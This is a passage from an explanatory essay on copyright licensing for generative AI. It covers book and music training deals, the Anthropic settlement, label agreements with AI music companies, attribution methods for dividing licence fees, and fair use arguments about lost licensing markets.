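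A limit that combines length with share works better. Under a limit of 50 words or 5 per cent of the work, whichever is less, a chatbot could output 50 words of a novel but only six of this song. The software would need to identify the work it was matching and its length, which is feasible for a database of lyrics that publishers supply, but not for everything on the internet. The limit would also stop the chatbot from giving the chorus to a student who wanted to quote it in an essay about the song, unless the student could object, as German uploaders do when they mark a post as a quotation.

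## Licences for training and for outputs

A licence can set the kind of numerical limit on copying that courts have avoided. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins invited some of its authors to license their books for AI training. According to press reports, the AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. Its model could output no more than 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book. The clearance specialist Deborah Mannis-Gardner thinks AI companies should pay for music too, through the system the music industry built for licensing samples.

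### Whether AI is sampling

In her 2026 op-ed, Mannis-Gardner argues that "AI is sampling" because a model can only rework the music it trained on, so every generated song remains tied to that music, as a song with a sample remains tied to the older record. She says the music industry already knows how to license samples, so AI companies should stop claiming fair use and start paying. She suggests applying Tracklib's model of pre-cleared music to AI, and says companies such as SourceAudio already do so.

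Her best example comes from the 2026 Winter Olympics, where two ice dancers skated to an AI-generated track with lyrics much like Bon Jovi's. This track replaced an earlier generated one that took several lines from "You Get What You Give" by New Radicals. The borrowed lyrics are good evidence of memorization, but the copying resembles interpolation more than sampling. Lyrics belong to the composition, so the publisher would have the obvious claim and the label might have none. Models also memorize famous works most, so two borrowings from hits are weak evidence about ordinary outputs.

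Her general claim, that AI can never generate anything new, is too strong. She points out that Jay-Z's "Hard Knock Life" would have no chorus without its sample from *Annie*. But if a developer removed one song from a generator's training data, almost every output would stay practically the same, except where the model had memorized that song. Generated music depends much more on the whole training set than on any one song, but copyright protects individual songs. Human songwriters also depend on all the music they have heard, and they don't get licences for it.

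The case for paying doesn't depend on that claim. Developers copy whole recordings for training, and that is a reproduction even if no output resembles any of them. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that Suno has admitted training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Whether Suno needed permission depends on fair use, not on whether its outputs are samples.

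Identifying the source of an output is a more serious problem. The price of a sample depends on which record the producer used and how much of it. Mannis-Gardner concedes that with AI it is often unclear how much a particular track contributed to an output. She calls this the one hiccup left to fix, but nobody can apply the terms of a sample licence without that information.

Getting consent from every owner is also impractical. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits that it trained on millions of recordings. The suit covers 60,202 recordings. Licensing just those at $2,500 each, Broussard's listed price for a moderate use of an obscure record, would cost about $150 million, and the compositions would cost extra.

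Being refused a licence does much less damage to an AI company than to a producer who has built a song around one sample. The company can do without any particular song as long as it has enough others, and a few large catalogues can supply them. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) that Suno released its v6 models in September 2026 without training on data from Universal or Sony.

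### Four permissions

A sample licence normally lets an artist release one song containing one sample. An AI company may need several kinds of permission, and a copyright owner can grant one without the others.

| Permission | Why the company may need it | Closest counterpart in music |
|---|---|---|
| To train on a work | Training involves copying the whole work | Copying a record into a private studio library |
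| To keep a model that has memorized the work | The weights may count as a copy | Keeping a sample stored in a sampler |
| To output recognisable parts of it | The output may infringe | Ordinary sample clearance |
| To imitate a performer's voice or style | Some states protect voices, though nobody owns a style | Hiring a sound-alike singer |

Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that licensing lets rightholders restrict how their works appear in chatbot answers, and that an author might license a work for training only. The HarperCollins terms come close to that, since they allow only short quotations.

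Developers can easily overlook the need for permission to keep a model after its training licence ends. The weights may still contain chapters of a licensed book. Unless the contract covers that period, the developer depends on a court finding that the weights are not a copy. The Munich court would probably side with the book's author.

A label's copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations of the performer's voice, but the performer may have separate rights under state law, such as Tennessee's 2024 statute against unauthorised voice imitation. On 1 September 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action alleging that Suno had commercially exploited their names and likenesses without consent. A licence from their labels would not necessarily have protected Suno from that claim. Imitating style alone doesn't legally require a licence, even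 if a company chooses to pay for one.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the claims in *Bartz* over pirated books is the largest known payment by an AI company to copyright owners, but it did not include a licence. Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the fund covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each, and owners had submitted claims for 91.3 per cent of them by April.

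The judge awarded the authors' lawyers about $101.6 million, a little over half of what they requested, and set aside about $20.8 million for expenses and administration. That leaves about $1.38 billion. Unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, so each claimed book should still earn roughly $3,100 before its author and publisher divide the payment.

In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, storage and training use of the listed books. They kept all claims about outputs and about anything the company did after 25 August 2025. The parties stated that the deal is not a licence to train on any copyrighted work. The Authors Guild told authors in *Slides from Anthropic Settlement What Authors Should Know* (2025) that claiming the money would not give Anthropic permission to keep using their books.

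Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, except where it has a duty to preserve evidence, but it doesn't have to destroy any model. It told the court that it had not used those datasets to train any commercially released model. If so, the $3,000 compensates more for piracy than for training.

The threat of statutory damages explains the size of the settlement better than the value of the books. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* multiplies 482,460 books by the maximum of $150,000 per book and gets $72 billion. The minimum of $750 per book gives about $360 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement. A developer that wants a book only for training can instead buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scan it, which Judge Alsup held to be fair use.

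Anthropic pays the same amount for every book, regardless of how famous it is or how much of it Claude memorized, whereas the price of a music sample rises with both fame and the amount taken. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely US copyright registration, so many authors whose books Anthropic downloaded get nothing.

### Record labels and AI music companies

Record companies sued the music generators in 2024 and began signing licensing deals with them in 2025. Angelo (2026) describes such deals in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* as a way to turn the targets of lawsuits into paying customers. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Der KI-Round-up* that by 3 December 2026 the major labels and their largest rivals all had agreements with some AI companies.

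| Companies | Date | Main public terms |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Settles Universal's lawsuit. A licensed service keeps users' creations inside the platform. |
| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Settles Warner's lawsuit. Artists choose whether Suno may use their names, voices and likenesses, and Suno limits downloads. |
| Klay with Universal, Sony and Warner | November 2025 | Klay trains its model only on licensed music. |
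| BMG and Believe with Suno | 2026 | The companies are partners in Suno's v6 models. |
| Universal and ElevenLabs | September 2026 | A new AI music platform. |

The companies have not published the prices, so outsiders cannot compare the deals with sample fees or calculate what the companies pay for each song. The restrictions on downloads are better evidence of what the labels want. Users who can download a generated track from Suno can upload it to streaming services, where it competes with the labels' own music for royalties. In July 2026 Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. In their brief in the Ross case, the American recording and music publishing associations complained that such tracks dilute the royalty pools.

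Suno's partnership with Warner and BMG lets users generate music inspired by participating artists' licensed songs, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. Spotify is also building a remix tool. If a user starts with a particular song, the company knows which song to pay for, much as a label knows which record a producer sampled. Mannis-Gardner's proposal would work best for services like these.

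Buying licences from some rights holders doesn't end disputes with the others. In September 2026 Universal and Sony claimed in a new suit that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Brody said that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed and user data, and Suno says the user data records which of two generated songs a person preferred. If an older model trained on unlicensed music had generated those songs, a new model could in principle learn something about that music from the preferences. The music publisher Round Hill is also suing Suno. It says damages could exceed $1 billion and that it doesn't intend to settle.

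Musicians disagree with the labels about who should receive the licensing money. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying or paying the session musicians who played on them. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the union relies on a clause in its labour agreement requiring payment for a "new use" of a recording. The labels reply that the agreement has no payment scale for AI and that the matter belongs in contract talks. Their request to dismiss the case was still pending in mid-September 2026. If the case continues, the union may get to see the confidential licences.

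The union also pointed out that the labels had accused the AI companies of harming human creators before granting them licences. The labels can fairly say that suing over unlicensed copying is consistent with selling permission, but that doesn't settle who should share in the fee. When samples were cleared, the musicians' contracts with their labels usually determined this.

### Licences for books and news

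Publishers' deals often cover more than permission to train. *AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing* (Argyle, Bradley and colleagues) describes agreements that let OpenAI train on news publishers' articles, including paywalled ones, and cite the publishers in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay the most prominent publishers more than $10 million a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with its owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products.

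These totals don't show the price of training rights alone. A publisher can also supply clean text, a large archive and new articles every day, and let a chatbot display parts of them. A fair use ruling would not give a developer any of these. Training rights might account for most of the price or very little of it.

Individual authors have less to sell and often don't know whether they own the right to sell it. Many publishing contracts predate generative AI, and the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson asks whether they gave publishers the training rights or left those rights with authors because nobody had such a use in mind (Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*). HarperCollins avoided the problem by asking its authors for consent. The Authors Guild has partnered with Created by Humans, a platform through which authors can license their books to AI developers.

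### Attribution software and collecting societies

Collecting societies have licensed music for more than a century. Each society licenses many composers' works together and divides the money among them. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched a pilot licence for AI music companies, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. Songfox has to use software from the attribution company Sureel, which tries to trace generated music back to the works that influenced it. STIM's members receive licence fees and a share of revenue. The German society GEMA proposed in 2024 that AI music companies pay 30 per cent of their net income, plus a share of what people later earn from the generated music.

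Attribution software can measure two different things. Similarity software compares an output with existing songs, which is useful for finding copies. But a generated blues resembles thousands of older blues songs, including some the model never encountered. Influence software instead estimates how much the output depends on each training song. A simple definition is:

influence of a song = score with all songs − score without that song

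The score measures how strongly the model favours the output. Calculating a song's influence exactly would mean training a new model for every song removed, so software has to estimate it. The definition also fails when songs overlap. Suppose two recordings contain the same tune, and the model's score for an output is 10 if it trained on either or both and 0 if it trained on neither. Removing either recording leaves the score at 10, so each gets an influence of zero, although the output depends entirely on that tune.

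One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a song's contribution over every order in which a developer might add the songs. Whichever recording comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5. This divides the credit sensibly but requires training even more models, and estimates for millions of songs are hard to check.

Payment systems don't have to be exact, and collecting societies have long used samples of what radio stations play to estimate what each composer is owed. The same approach could work for AI if musicians accept the formula as a fair convention. A musician who sued would still have to prove that a particular output had copied a particular song, because the formula would not show that.

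### Individual, collective and statutory licences

The main ways to license training differ in how much they cost to run, who can refuse and who gets paid.

| | Individual clearance | Collective licence | Statutory payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, because the company negotiates with every owner | Lower, because one society negotiates for many owners, but it has to divide the money | No negotiation, but someone must set the rate and distribute the money |
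| Veto | Every owner | Usually only by staying out or opting out | None, unless the law allows an opt-out |
| Who is paid | Owners whose works the company wants | The society's members | Everyone who qualifies under the law and can be found |

Suppose a music generator takes in $200 million a year and pays 30 per cent of it, or $60 million, into a pool for the 10 million songs in its training data. Equal shares would give each song $6 a year. If the pool instead paid by estimated influence, and 80 per cent of the money went to the top 1 per cent of songs, those songs would earn an average of $480 each and the rest about $1.21.

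| Way of dividing the $60 million | Each of the top 100,000 songs | Each of the other 9.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6 | $6 |
| Estimated influence | $480 | $1.21 |

Under equal shares, if half of each song's payment goes to the composition and is split among four writers, each receives 75 cents a year. Under the influence formula, a society that spends $2 a year on each song's records and payments would spend more on most songs than it paid out for them. Clearing songs individually would cost far more, since even $200 of a lawyer's time per song would total $2 billion. But a label that owned three million of the songs would receive $18 million a year from equal shares. This helps explain why a licence can be attractive to a large catalogue owner and nearly worthless to a single songwriter.

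Samuelson similarly concludes that the costs of a compulsory scheme would probably exceed the payouts. She adds that nobody knows how much each work contributes to a general-purpose model. Outside music, few societies represent enough owners, and many works on the internet have no clear owner. Competing publishers would also need an exemption from antitrust law to agree on a price.

The Google Books dispute shows how hard it is to create a collective licence. Google and the plaintiffs proposed a settlement that would have paid $60 per book and let Google sell access to the scans, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to a registry for copyright owners. Owners could opt out. The court rejected the settlement. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence with a similar aim, and most responses were negative.

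Congress has created statutory payments for covers of published songs and for cable retransmission of broadcasts. In 1992 it put a levy on digital audio recorders to compensate copyright owners for home copying, but the computer industry got hard drives excluded. People then copied music with computers and MP3 players, which the levy didn't cover. A law on AI training would have a similar problem if developers could change their methods to fall outside its definitions.

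### Who gains if licences become compulsory

Samuelson warns that if developers had to buy licences, large AI companies would be happy to see newer competitors shut out. Patently-O's *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* (2025) makes a similar point about settlements, which a company with Anthropic's reserves can afford. Samuelson also worries about non-profit researchers, because courts will set the fair use rules in cases against very large companies.

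Licensing can also entrench large rightholders. Universal has licensed Udio, Klay and ElevenLabs but is still suing Suno, so its choices affect which music generators can offer famous artists. Suno accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use copyright to gain control beyond what the law gives them. Suno copied music before it made this accusation, but a few companies that can veto the use of much of the world's popular music do have power over new competitors.

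Leaving the question to the courts doesn't protect small companies, though. Ross Intelligence shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of a lawsuit that was still going five years later. The start-ups Klay and Songfox did get licences, and a new company can afford a share of revenue more easily than a large fixed fee. Patently-O argues for a statutory or collective training licence, perhaps with opt-outs, to avoid the cost of separate negotiations and stop individual owners from blocking a deal. If the price were the same for everyone, a start-up could get the same music as OpenAI without asking Universal. But musicians who object to AI on principle could refuse only if the law gave them an opt-out.

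### Whether a licensing market weakens fair use

These deals may also change the law. Owners argue under the fourth fair use factor that unlicensed training costs them licence fees. Developers reply that this is circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee, and Judge Chhabria held the same in *Kadrey*.

Courts have partly avoided this circularity by limiting which lost licence fees count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Copyright Clearance Center already sold photocopying licences, so a market for them existed. Samuelson notes that courts in other cases refused to treat an owner's willingness to license as proof that a user had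 to pay.

Judges who have ruled on AI disagree about whether lost income from training licences counts as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria did not count it, but Bibas did in the Ross case. At the appeal hearing, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had shown that a market existed when it paid a third party for training material after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross replied that it was the only company using headnotes for AI, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

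AI music companies can't easily make Ross's argument now, because several of their competitors buy licences. But many of those deals also settled lawsuits or covered voices, new products and access to data, so the payments are weak evidence of what training permission alone is worth. As James Gibson warned about sample licences, companies that pay out of caution can make a market look more established than it would otherwise be. If a court counted every such deal, plaintiffs could create evidence for their own case by suing.

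A fairer test would be whether a developer could realistically have bought the permissions it needed. This is increasingly possible for recorded music, because a few labels own large catalogues and collecting societies represent many composers, but it is probably not possible for text from millions of websites. The fourth fair use factor could therefore favour music companies and still favour a developer that trains on ordinary web pages.

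The labels' case against Suno may be an early test of this in music. On 30 October 2026 Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). Brody has said it is wrong to see Suno's partnerships as a way of acquiring training data. That statement would help Suno deny that a market for training licences exists, but he also said that Suno trained v6 partly on data licensed from those partners.
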